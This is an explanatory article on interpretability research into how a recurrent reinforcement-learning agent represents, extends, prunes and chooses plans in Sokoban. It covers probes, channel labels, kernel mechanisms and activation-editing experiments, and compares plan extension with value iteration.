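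Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI research agents could rediscover these results when given Bush and colleagues' research question and a trained Sokoban network, but not the findings. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of 11 findings. They did best on the probing results and did not discover that the plans grow from both ends. This suggests that the probing results are easier to reproduce than the interpretation of how plans grow, although the check is not entirely independent because Chung was also one of Bush's co-authors.

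### Editing the decoded plan

A probe can find information that the network does not use. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which box the agent would move next, and it reached an F1 of 74.2%. When they changed the activations so that the probe predicted another box, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5% of cases, so the information the probe found had little direct influence on the agent's moves.

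Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plans. To make the network represent direction *k* on a square, they added the probe's weights $w_k$ to that square's 32 cell-state numbers. They tested this on 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter route.

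At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had moved there or pushed the box off that square. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
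|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, but several averages near 30% suggest that merely disturbing the short route can sometimes send the agent the other way. The probe vectors worked much more often. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed on squares they had not edited, forming a connected route along the longer path. The network evidently used the edited squares to build the rest of its plan.

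Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder version, with 24,000 edits on ordinary hard levels. For a probe with weights *p*, they changed the activations *h* by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. With α at 30, the box followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many failures occurred where the new direction would have got the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%, though this is a lenient measure.

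Edits to the agent's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, far below Bush and colleagues' success rates. The levels probably explain much of the difference. Bush and colleagues' agent had a free choice between two paths, and they edited several squares repeatedly. On ordinary levels, the next push largely determines where the agent has to walk, so changing its direction on one square conflicts with the plan for the boxes. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues steered a box for four steps. When they stopped, the network switched from the imposed route to a shorter one.

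Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies with more accurate probes also gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels, which fits the idea that the agent uses its plans. This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve together during training.

### Whether the network compares plans

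The edits show that the decoded directions affect behaviour, but neither the edits nor the probes show how the network computes them. Taufeeque and colleagues also found an accurate long-term plan in a residual network, which computes its plan from scratch at every step. The box probe for that network reached an F1 of 84.5% on a different set of levels. A probe can therefore find similar plans in networks that compute them in different ways.

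Bush and colleagues interpret the revised routes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw revisions, but found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once and chooses the best. They conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. A route could change without the network comparing complete plans, for example if a local rule removed a segment that ran into a wall.

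The probes are poorly suited to settling this because they output only one answer per square. If a square held strong activations for both "up" and "right", the probe would output only the stronger one. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the planned directions from individual channels.

The 2024 study also probed the network for values. A probe that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's own estimate of the return. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and their predictions showed no visible pattern of values for different plans. A probe that read only each channel's average over the board was nearly as accurate as the whole-board probe.

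Taufeeque and colleagues think these probes are probably measuring the number of squares on the agent's planned route. Each step has a fixed penalty, so the length of the route nearly determines the return. If they are right, the information about value comes from the plan, which is the reverse of how value iteration works.

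## Channels that store the planned moves square by square

A linear probe combines all the activations on a square into one prediction, which hides how the network arranges its plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the channels one at a time. The paper later became *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which they presented at ICLR 2026. The paper studies the same DRC(3,3) agent as the 2024 work. Each of the agent's three layers outputs 32 channels, so there are 96 grids of numbers to explain.

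More than half of these grids hold planned moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. If a box-movement channel is strongly active on a square, the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction. Other path channels represent the agent's own steps in the same way.

### A plan for one box

In the level below, P is the player, X is a box and T is its target. The agent plans to push the box down twice and then right twice. A 1 marks a square where the channel is active.

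```
     Level         Box-down       Box-right
    1 2 3 4        1 2 3 4        1 2 3 4
A   . P . .        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
B   . X . .        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 0
C   . . . .        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 0
D   . . . T        0 0 0 0        0 1 1 0
```

The box moves down from B2 and C2, so the box-down channel is active on those two squares. It moves right from D2 and D3, so the box-right channel is active there. The target, D4, stays at 0 in both channels because the box stops there.

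Starting at the box and following the active squares recovers the order of the moves, so no part of the network has to store the list "down, down, right, right". A longer route activates more squares but needs no extra channels, which suits a network that applies the same kernels at every square. The layout also explains why the probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* could read a direction from the activations at a single square. A value iteration network also has one grid per action, but this similarity doesn't mean that the activations described here are values.

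The agent needs six moves to carry out this plan. It pushes down twice, which takes it to C2 with the box just below it on D2. It then steps left to C1 and down to D1, and pushes right twice. The agent's channels would therefore look different from the box's:

| Channel | Active squares |
|---|---|
| Box-down | B2, C2 |
| Box-right | D2, D3 |
| Agent-down | A2, B2, C1 |
| Agent-left | C2 |
| Agent-right | D1, D2 |

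On C2 the box has to go down but the agent has to go left. With only one set of direction channels, the two instructions would conflict.

In the real channels, activations vary continuously, and some channels use negative numbers to mark a planned move. Going by the offsets that Taufeeque and colleagues list, only 25 of the 96 channels line up exactly with the board, and most of the others are shifted one square up, left or both. For example, L2H9 (channel 9 of the output *h* in layer 2, with layers numbered from 0) holds planned pushes to the right, but its activations appear one square above the squares they refer to.

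### The 96 channels

Taufeeque and colleagues watched each channel while the agent played, guessed its purpose, and tested that guess. They sorted the channels into seven groups.

| Group | What the channels hold | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Planned pushes in one direction | 20 (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) |
| Agent movement | Planned agent moves in one direction | 10 (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) |
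| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, on the agent's square | 4 (one per direction) |
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, copied to every square | 4 (one per direction) |
| Entity | Positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. The other 37 mostly hold information that the network needs only briefly.

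The agent has four dedicated channels for moving right and only one for moving left, although the two directions are equally important in Sokoban. Training doesn't require symmetry, and the combined channels may make up the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest two reasons why each direction has several channels. Having channels in different layers lets a plan grow by several squares within one step, since each layer can extend it by one square. Different channels also store moves for different periods in the future.

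### Two moves on one square

If two boxes cross the same square, the network needs more than a single box-down channel and a single box-right channel. Suppose the agent will push one box right from C2 on move 5 and another box down from C2 on move 25. Both moves belong in the plan, but the network must not act on the down move while the first box is on C2.

The network has separate channels for short-term moves, roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term moves, roughly steps 10 to 50. The paper's appendix labels 7 of the 20 box channels as long-term, with at least one for each direction, but only one of the 10 agent channels. This fits the earlier probe results, which suggested that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and works out the agent's steps as they are needed.

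Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each channel predicts moves using the AUC, or area under the curve. An AUC of 95% means that, 95% of the time, the channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than on a randomly chosen square where it won't. The short-term box channels score above 95% for moves in the next 10 steps, and the long-term channels approach that level for later moves. The AUC measures only how well a channel ranks squares, so it can be high even if no single threshold cleanly separates squares with planned moves from the rest.

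The next test used squares from which a box was pushed in a direction other than down at time 0 and from which a box was pushed down later. On average, the long-term down channels were active on these squares well before time 0. The short-term down channels became active only after the first push.

The network's gates hold back the second move until the first has been made. In the example, the long-term down channel keeps sending a signal from C2 to the short-term down channel, but the short-term right channel keeps the down channel's input gate nearly shut on that square, so the signal has little effect. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the right channel becomes inactive, the gate opens, and the planned push down appears in the short-term down channel. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this by averaging the signals entering one down channel, L1H17. They found similar transitions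 in the other directions, except that the long-term up channel did not fade after the first push as the others did.

The channel for rightward moves turns off after the move because the network receives the new board as input. Kernels that detect the agent or a box in its new position send the path channels a signal with the opposite sign to the plan, which erases the move just made. The plan therefore loses its earliest moves first as the agent carries it out.

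Two active directions on the same square can mean two separate moves, but early in a level they can also mean that the network has not yet chosen between two routes for one box. The short-term channels then compete until one direction wins, while the long-term channels do not compete, which protects later moves.

### From the plan to the next move

The agent makes only one move at a time, so the network has to pick the next move out of the whole plan. It first converts planned box pushes into planned agent moves. To push a box down, the agent must stand directly above it and move down, so the agent-down channel L1H18 copies the box-down channel L1H17, shifted one square up.

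In the small level, this shift turns the planned box pushes from B2 and C2 into agent moves from A2 and B2. The same kind of shift to the left would turn the box-right squares, D2 and D3, into agent-right squares, D1 and D2. Together, the two shifts give four of the agent's six moves. The other two, left from C2 and down from C1, don't involve a box. The agent channels can fill these in with their own kernels for extending a route.

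The four grid next-action channels then isolate the move on the agent's current square. Several signals contribute:

- The agent-movement channels supply the planned directions.
- Another channel marks where the agent is standing.
- Planned moves in one direction suppress the next-action channels for the other three.
- Some gates subtract the box channels from the agent channels, which separates walking from pushing.

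In the small level, agent-down is active on A2, B2 and C1, but the agent is on A2, so only that square should become strongly active in the next-action channel for down. This happens in the second of the step's three ticks. By the third tick, the network has taken the maximum over the whole board and copied it to every square of the matching pooled channel. The final fully connected layer can then read the next action from any square.

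Channel L2H27 marks the agent's position in the first tick and is the pooled channel for moving left in the third. A channel can do different jobs at different ticks, so giving each one a single label is a simplification.

### Erasing what the channels remember

If the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, erasing their memory should hurt the agent's performance more than erasing the memory of the other channels. To erase the memory of a set of channels, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous observation with an empty memory and copied the result into those channels. The channels then held only what the network could work out from one observation in a single step. They used this method because setting the channels to zero would also have disrupted calculations that don't depend on memory.

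On medium-difficulty levels, clearing all 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing random sets of 37 path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

The experiment measures how much useful information the channels carry from one step to the next, not how important they are. The next-action channels are among the 37 that did little damage, but the network recomputes them at every step, so they carry over almost nothing. The 10.5% drop suggests that some of the other channels carry useful information between steps.

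The agent also solved many levels without its stored plan. Nine convolutions can rebuild part of a plan from a single image, and the memoryless residual network trained alongside the DRC solved 59.4% of medium levels.

The network evidently carries most of its plan in its output *h*, which its convolutions take as input at the next tick, although an LSTM is designed to keep long-lasting information in its cell state. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by only about 21%. When they did the same to *h*, the agent could not solve any level. Using averages may also disturb the network in other ways, because the outputs never look like that in normal play. The experiment that cleared the path channels avoids this problem by using activations that the network itself produced.

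### Changing the plan by hand

A channel might be active during a move without causing it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 moves from Boxoban levels and edited the channels according to their labels to try to change the agent's action. An edit succeeded if it could make the agent take any alternative action they targeted. The table also gives the 2024 probes' scores on the lenient best-case measure for comparison.

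| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, 2024 | 20.7% |

The next-action channels are so close to the output that their scores provide little evidence about planning, though they confirm that the network takes its next move from these channels. The box-channel result is more informative, because the network has to translate a planned push into a step before the agent can act on it.

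The box channels outperform the box probe by only 3.8 percentage points, and the margins of error overlap slightly. The two studies also drew their test moves separately, and the probe was tested only on hard levels. The agent channels outperform the agent probe much more clearly, possibly because so many channels are offset from the board. The probe edits changed the activations at a single position, where some of the values represent neighbouring squares. Edits guided by the labels can account for these offsets.

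Taufeeque and colleagues explain the agent channels' low score by noting that these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box. They did not restrict the test to moves without a push. In the small level, four of the six moves are pushes, so by this account an edit to the agent channels could work only on the other two. The explanation is plausible because the next-action channels also receive signals directly from the box channels. Scoring pushes and walking steps separately could test it.

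These edits test only whether the channels control the agent's next action. The evidence that a push stored in a long-term channel will happen 30 steps later comes from the channels' accuracy as predictors and the handover to the short-term channels, neither of which involves editing the distant part of a plan.

### How well the labels fit

People assigned the labels by eye, so they may have seen the patterns they hoped to find. Taufeeque and colleagues had also tried several more automatic methods, including sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into simpler features, and programs that search for the important connections. None worked well on this network.

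To check the labels, they fitted a linear formula to each channel. Its inputs were five facts about each square of the current board, such as whether it holds a box or an empty target, and twelve facts about the agent's future moves. The table shows the average correlation between the formulas' predictions and the channels' activations, with and without the facts about future moves.

| Group | All facts | Current board only |
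|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent movement, including next-action channels | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| No label | 40.2% | 15.5% |

Future moves clearly improve the fit for the path channels but make little difference for the entity channels, as expected from their labels. But a correlation of 66.4% means the formula accounts for only about 44% of the variation in a typical box channel. The fit ranges from 36% to 86% across box channels.

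Taufeeque and colleagues regard these correlations as lower bounds. The formula uses only whether a move eventually happened, so it cannot reproduce a plan that builds up gradually or a route that the network represented and then dropped. It also does not distinguish near moves from distant ones. These limitations would lower the correlations even if every label were right, but partly wrong labels would lower them too.

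The formula fits the unlabelled channels almost as well as the combined ones, and it relies heavily on future moves for both. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels therefore probably hold parts of the plan in a form that nobody has recognised, and the two groups may not be clearly distinct. The paper is inconsistent about how much the unlabelled channels matter. An appendix describes them as not very useful, while the main text says they are sometimes important and seem to matter more on harder levels.

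All these labels and tests come from a single trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) agents trained on Sokoban work the same way, because separately trained ones perform similarly and also benefit from extra thinking time. They acknowledge they can't prove this, and similar behaviour is only weak evidence of similar internals. The evidence also covers only one architecture and one game, and a transformer might store its plan differently.

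All the boxes share the same channels, so an active square in a box-down channel does not show which box the push is for. The split between short-term and long-term channels gives only a rough order of the moves. Yet the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second box, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how the network decides when to switch.

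## How convolution kernels extend, prune and choose plans

The network stores its plan in the path channels. To find out how the plan gets there, Taufeeque and colleagues read the weights of the kernels that connect the channels to one another. These kernels are the same on every level, whereas probes and pictures of activations describe only the levels on which the activations were recorded. The DRC's three recurrent layers contain nearly 50,000 kernels of nine weights each, so they needed the channel labels to decide which kernels to look at.

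### A simpler formula for each update

Taufeeque and colleagues first checked which parts of the ConvLSTM they could ignore. As the previous section showed, the agent relies much less on its cell state than on its output *h*. It relies even less on the forget gate. Replacing that gate with its average at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by only 2.7%. When they did the same to the input gate, the output gate or the new content, the agent could not solve any levels, just as when they replaced *h*.

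They therefore treated whatever a channel keeps from its old memory as a constant, μ, which simplifies the update to:

$$h \approx o \tanh(\mu + i\,j)$$

In the paper's notation, *i* is the new content (*u* in the earlier formula), *j* is the input gate, and *o* is the output gate. The input gate lies between 0 and 1, while *i* and *o* lie between −1 and 1, so the output gate can both shrink an activation and reverse its sign.

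Suppose μ is 0, *i* and *j* are both 0.9, and *o* is 0.8. The activation *h* is then 0.54. If another channel nearly shuts the input gate, lowering *j* to 0.1, *h* drops to 0.07. If a wall changes *o* to −0.8, *h* becomes −0.54. In the network, competing channels shut one another's gates, and walls create negative activations that remove bad routes.

The signs make the kernels harder to read because the same copying operation can use positive weights in one kernel and negative weights in another. For example, the box-down channel L1H17 marks planned moves with negative numbers, while the agent-down channel L1H18, which copies it one square up, uses positive ones. The kernels for *i* and *o* have positive weights, so the negative input makes both *i* and *o* negative, and their product is positive. The kernel for *j* needs negative weights because a negative input has to open the gate.

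### Starting and lengthening a route

The encoder's two convolutions have no nonlinear function between or after them, so one can merge them with the kernels applied to their output. This gives each gate a single 9×9 kernel over the board image, with which it can respond to objects up to four squares away.

These merged kernels start short segments of a plan. Near a box or the agent, they activate squares in the channel's direction, so a box-right channel becomes active to the right of the box. Near a target, they activate squares in the opposite direction, because a box moving right reaches the target from the left. Some channels start segments only from one end. For example, the output-gate kernel of L0H17, a box-right channel, responds to boxes and the agent but not to targets.

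Linear plan extension kernels then lengthen each segment by one square in a straight line. In idealised form, the two kernels from a box-right channel to a box-right channel look like this, with *w* as a positive weight:

```
Forward        Backward
0 0 0          0 0 0
w 0 0          0 0 w
0 0 0          0 0 0
```

The forward kernel reads the square to the left of the current one, because a box that the plan moves right from there will arrive at the current square and can keep going. The backward kernel reads the square to the right, because a box that the plan moves right from there could have come from the current square.

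Turn kernels pass a route from one direction to another. A single kernel from box-down to box-right can handle turns in both forward and backward planning:

```
0 t 0
0 0 t
0 0 0
```

The upper *t* extends a downward route by adding a move to the right. The other *t* extends a plan backward. If the plan moves a box down from the square on the right, the box could have reached that square by moving right from the current one.

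The turn weights are smaller than the linear ones, so the network tends to continue straight and turns where straight extension stops. According to the slides for the paper's conference presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, the kernels add turns near walls and near squares where a perpendicular direction is active.

These kernels encode some of the rules of Sokoban, since each one matches the change in position that a push produces. But the idealised kernels do not check whether the agent can reach the correct side of the box. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which search for routes from the agent to the boxes.

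The weights also explain the growth patterns that *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found with probes. Routes grow from boxes and targets because the encoder starts segments at both, and several routes grow at once because the network applies the same kernels at every square.

The idealised patterns are clearest in averages over many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels from one box-down channel to another, and many showed the expected pattern, but most did not. The averages show what the kernels tend to do together, and the irregular kernels may have other, unidentified functions.

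### Stopping at walls and targets

The extension kernels alone would extend a route past its target or into a wall. The encoder and the channels that mark targets and other objects prevent this by sending negative signals to the path channels on squares where a route should end. These signals cancel the positive ones from the extension kernels.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in the output gate of a box-right channel, L1H13. They applied the forward and backward kernels to a finished route in L0H17. The resulting activity extended past both ends of the route, including onto the target. The encoder and a target channel made negative contributions there, which stopped the route from growing.

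In the small Sokoban level from the previous section, the planned rightward pushes start from D2 and D3, and the target is D4. The forward kernel would also activate box-right on D4, which would push the box off the target, but the negative signal from the target prevents this.

### Choosing between two equally good routes

In that small level, the box could also go right twice and then down twice. Both routes take four pushes, although the second would take the agent eight moves in total instead of six. If the network planned both, its box channels would look like this:

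```
     Level         Box-down       Box-right
    1 2 3 4        1 2 3 4        1 2 3 4
A   . P . .        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
B   . X . .        0 1 0 1        0 1 1 0
C   . . . .        0 1 0 1        0 0 0 0
D   . . . T        0 0 0 0        0 1 1 0
```

The encoder could begin with the box's square, B2, in both channels, and the squares next to the target, C4 in box-down and D3 in box-right. The linear kernels would then add C2 and B3 going forward, and B4 and D2 going backward. The turn kernels would strengthen the corners where the segments meet. Only B2 has two active directions, so the network has to choose one there.

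The network chooses between plans by a winner-take-all mechanism. On average, the kernels between short-term channels for different directions have negative weights, so each direction suppresses the others on its square. Each direction also supports itself, and the down channels do this more strongly than the right channels, so down wins a tie between the two.

For example, suppose the values for down and right both start at 0.5. In each round, down's new value is 1.2 times its old value minus half of right's old value, and right's new value is 1.1 times its old value minus half of down's old value. Negative results become zero.

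| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 |

At first both values fall, but right falls faster. Once it reaches zero, nothing holds down back, and down begins to recover.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed the real network on a level with the same two kinds of route. They number steps and ticks from 0, so the three ticks in each step are 0, 1 and 2.

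| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Both routes were already visible, and down and right were about equally active on the box's square |
| Step 0, tick 1 to step 2, tick 1 | Linear and turn kernels extended the routes until they met stopping signals |
| Step 1, tick 2 | Down won on the box's square |

In normal play, the agent makes its first move after tick 2 of step 0. It would therefore move once before the network had settled on a route, which may be one reason extra thinking time helps.

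When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This shows that those kernels are necessary for choosing between the routes, at least on this level. The experiment is stronger evidence than the shape of the kernels alone, because it changes only the proposed mechanism.

The individual channels show that the network can hold two routes for the same box at the same time, and the kernels show how it drops one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign of several plans held at once or of a mechanism for deciding between them.

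Winner-take-all competition could also explain why the network sometimes kept its old route after Bush and colleagues opened a shorter one. A complete route is already strongly active, so it can suppress a new route before the new one has grown. The first route to connect can therefore win even if it is longer.

### Backtracking from a dead end

A route can also look promising at first and then run into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues studied this on a 20×20 level. The map below is a much simpler version, which leaves out the space that the agent would need to move around:

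```
# # # # # # #
# E . . . B #
# # # # # . #
# X . . . F #
# # # # # . #
# # # # # T #
# # # # # # #
```

X is the box and T its target. F is a fork, B a bend and E a dead end. The correct route goes from X to F and then down to T. The network also plans backward from T, which leads to a mistake and then a correction:

1. The backward route grows up from T to F, using a box-down channel.
2. At F it could continue up or turn left towards the box. The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so winner-take-all favours going up.
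3. At B a wall blocks the way up. A turn kernel passes the route to a box-right channel, and it grows left until it meets the wall beyond E.
4. At that wall, the output gate becomes strongly negative, which makes the box-right activation negative too.
5. The forward kernels carry this negative activation from E back towards B, and the box-down activation at F weakens.
6. The alternative at F is now free to grow. The new route extends left and joins the one growing forward from X.

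The network uses the same kernels to extend routes and to undo them. The forward kernels normally extend a route in the direction of the pushes. When a route that has grown backward reaches a dead end, they also carry the negative activation back along it. The backward kernels do the same for a route that has grown forward. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

On the real level, the backward route had run into the wall by step 5, tick 1. According to the conference slides, the network had found the correct route by step 9, tick 1, which the paper labels T28 (9 × 3 + 1 ticks). The correction therefore took at most 12 ticks, or four steps.

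To test the explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the negative activations near the wall with positive ones of the same size. The network then planned a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

They repeated the test on moves from 512 levels, selecting cases where a planned square's activation fell by more than half in a single step after a neighbouring square had been negative in the same path channel. Making the negative square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels (plus or minus 5.0 points) and 48.9% in the short-term channels (plus or minus 3.3).

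Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activations in the short-term channels, including winner-take-all and rules that keep boxes from getting stuck. They expect that removing those cases from the test would raise the figure, but they did not try it.

The test also changes two signals at once. Making a negative square positive removes the signal that should prune the route, but it also adds a positive signal that could keep a neighbouring square active even if something else had originally deactivated it. Setting the negative square to zero would separate these effects. The percentages also cover only cases that already looked like backtracking, so they do not measure how often the network backtracks or how many levels it solves by doing so.

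### How fast plans grow

A 3×3 kernel can extend a route by one square, and the DRC applies nine layers in sequence for each move. A route can therefore grow by at most nine squares at each end per move, in addition to the squares that the encoder activates at the start. It reaches this limit only if every layer extends it.

The observed speed is lower, but its exact value is unclear. Taufeeque and colleagues write that on the 20×20 level, planned routes reached 7–10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps, but the picture they cite shows the fourth tick (step 1, tick 0).

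| Time allowed | Layers applied | Average speed for 7–10 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 36 | 1.8–2.5 squares per step |
| Four ticks | 12 | 5.3–7.5 squares per step |

The picture has the same labels in the paper and the slides, so steps may have been confused with ticks in the text. If the encoder accounted for four of the squares, the most it can, the kernels would have added the other 3–6 in four ticks, or about 2.3–4.5 per step. In the corridor test by Bush and colleagues, each extra step was enough for about four more squares, near the upper end of that range.

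The 2024 study also measured how the plan grew, by counting the squares on which a probe predicted a box push. This number rose by 1.37 squares per step on average, and by 2.03 per step while the agent was pacing in a cycle. These figures are net changes, not speeds of propagation, because new squares can appear at several places at once while the network removes others. Some of the difference between the two averages may arise because each push the agent carries out deletes a square from the plan, and the agent never pushes a box while pacing.

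### Why plans fade on large boards

When small classifiers chose the moves on these larger boards, the network solved the 20×20 version of the backtracking level but failed on the 30×30 and 40×40 versions. On the 40×40 board, the activations weakened as the route grew, and the plan could not extend beyond 10–15 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied by 1.2 the kernels applied to the recurrent layers' outputs and left the encoder's kernels unchanged. The changed network solved the 40×40 level and zigzag levels up to 25×25. The original network had failed on zigzag levels of 16×16 and larger.

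A small change in weights can have this effect because the activation on each square depends on the activation on the square before it. Suppose the activation on each new square is tanh(*wx*), where *x* is the activation on the previous square, and the first square on the route has an activation of 0.8.

| Weight *w* | Activation after 15 squares | Activation on a very long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
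| 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The signal eventually disappears if the weight is below 1, but settles at a fixed strength if the weight is above 1, because tanh limits its growth. The real network is more complicated, and its plans still faded on much larger boards after the change. Training on small boards does little to favor weights that preserve a plan over longer distances.

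The paper gives conflicting accounts of how much scaling the 40×40 level needed. The main text of the ICLR 2026 version gives a factor of 1.4, while the appendix gives 1.2. The appendix also shows that with a factor of 1.4 on that level, the plan got stuck in a loop, the network could not backtrack, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. The correct factor is therefore probably 1.2.

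The failure at 1.4 fits the account of backtracking. Stronger kernels make a route last longer, but they also make a bad route harder to remove. The weights must be strong enough to carry a plan across the board, but not so strong that negative signals can't overcome it.

The small classifiers stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the recurrent layers. But it can't be attributed to the plan extension kernels alone, because the scaling changed every kernel that reads the layers' outputs. The results were worse when Taufeeque and colleagues scaled only the kernels of the path channels, or all the weights in the network, so some of the other channels may also help sustain long plans.

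### When the mechanism appears in training

The winner-take-all mechanism was present by about 19 million training steps, within the first 1% of the network's 2 billion.

The benefit from extra thinking time developed more slowly. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the agent at different points in training, comparing its success with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it stayed steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They suspect that the agent became better at deciding for itself when to take extra time, so forced thinking steps added less.

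This order makes sense if the network needs a way to choose between routes before it can benefit from extra time. But many abilities improve during early training, so the timing alone does not show that winner-take-all caused the benefit. A direct test would be to disable the kernels between directions at several points in training and measure whether thinking steps still help.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four other networks trained from different random starting weights. Each network's channels need their own labels, because box-right may be channel 13 in one network and channel 5 in another. The tests of backtracking and weight scaling described above used only the original network, so they don't show how much these mechanisms vary between networks.

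### Behaviour that the kernels do not explain

Even in the original network, the known kernels are not enough to fully predict which route will win. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason, and the new plan is not necessarily better. Any channel that slightly raises the activation of one route or lowers that of another could change which route wins, and 21 channels still have no label.

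Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and the target are at most about 10–15 squares apart. The extension kernels explain how a route gets longer, and the encoder can detect objects up to four squares away, but neither explains how a route heads for something ten squares away.

The kernels also do not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. They extend all the boxes' routes at the same time, and winner-take-all only determines which direction a box should go from a square.

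## Sokoban plan extension compared with the Bellman backup

Plan extension and the Bellman backup both recompute every square from its neighbours, using the same rule everywhere. They look most alike when there is a single box among walls. In this case, if we ignore the agent's position, value iteration needs one action value for each square and direction, and the DRC's box channels also hold numbers for each square and direction.

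| | Bellman backup | Plan extension in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| What a square stores | For each direction, the return from pushing the box that way and choosing well afterwards | For each direction, how strongly the network plans that push |
| Direction of spread | Backward from rewards | Backward from targets and forward from boxes |
| Reward | Each backup adds the reward for the move | The encoder starts routes near targets, but the path channels do not add up rewards |
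| Discount and step cost | A fixed factor and a fixed cost per move | Neither, although activations can fade along a route |
| Choice of direction | Takes the maximum and keeps the other action values | Directions suppress one another until one remains |
| Walls | Rule out a move | Send negative signals that stop a route and can spread back along it |
| Stopping | When the values no longer change | A route stops at walls and targets, while the network runs three ticks per step regardless |

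The small Sokoban level from the earlier sections shows how different the stored numbers are:

```
    1 2 3 4
A   . P . .
B   . X . .
C   . . . .
D   . . . T
```

With the rewards from the first section and no discount, pushing the box down twice and then right twice takes six moves and returns 1 + 10 − 0.6 = 10.4. Pushing it right first takes eight moves and returns 10.2. Value iteration would store 10.4 for the first push down and 10.2 for the step left that begins the other route.

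It would also store values for positions that never occur. If the box were on C3 with the player directly above it, the player could finish in four moves, so pushing down from there is worth 10.6. The box-down channel holds roughly 0 on C3 because the planned route does not go there. A path channel records whether a push is part of the plan, while an action value records how good the push would be if the box got there. The short-term box channels predict which pushes will happen very well. True action values would probably predict them poorly, since they are high near a target whether or not a box passes through.

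When choosing between directions, a Bellman backup selects the largest action value but keeps the others in the table, so the 10.2 is still available if a new wall blocks the first route. In the Sokoban network, winner-take-all drives the losing direction to zero, so the network has to build that route again.

Backtracking has no counterpart in value iteration. In the previous section's example, the network had to retreat from a dead end before it tried the other direction at the fork. A Bellman backup would pass the fork's value, in the same round, to every square from which the agent can push a box onto the fork. Updating one of these squares does not rule out updating another, so there would be nothing to retract.

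### From "value function" to "path channels"

In the abstract of their paper's first version, Taufeeque and colleagues called the path activations analogous to a value function. Each square has a separate activation for each direction, so the closest match is the action value Q. They argue that targets start routes with positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the extension kernels carry both along the route. Where two directions compete, the one with the stronger activation wins, as the one with the higher action value would. Other channels can therefore change the plan by adding activation to a route or subtracting it.

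They also list several differences from a classical search:

- The network treats each box separately instead of representing the whole position.
- Each layer has its own copy of the plan, with its own activations.
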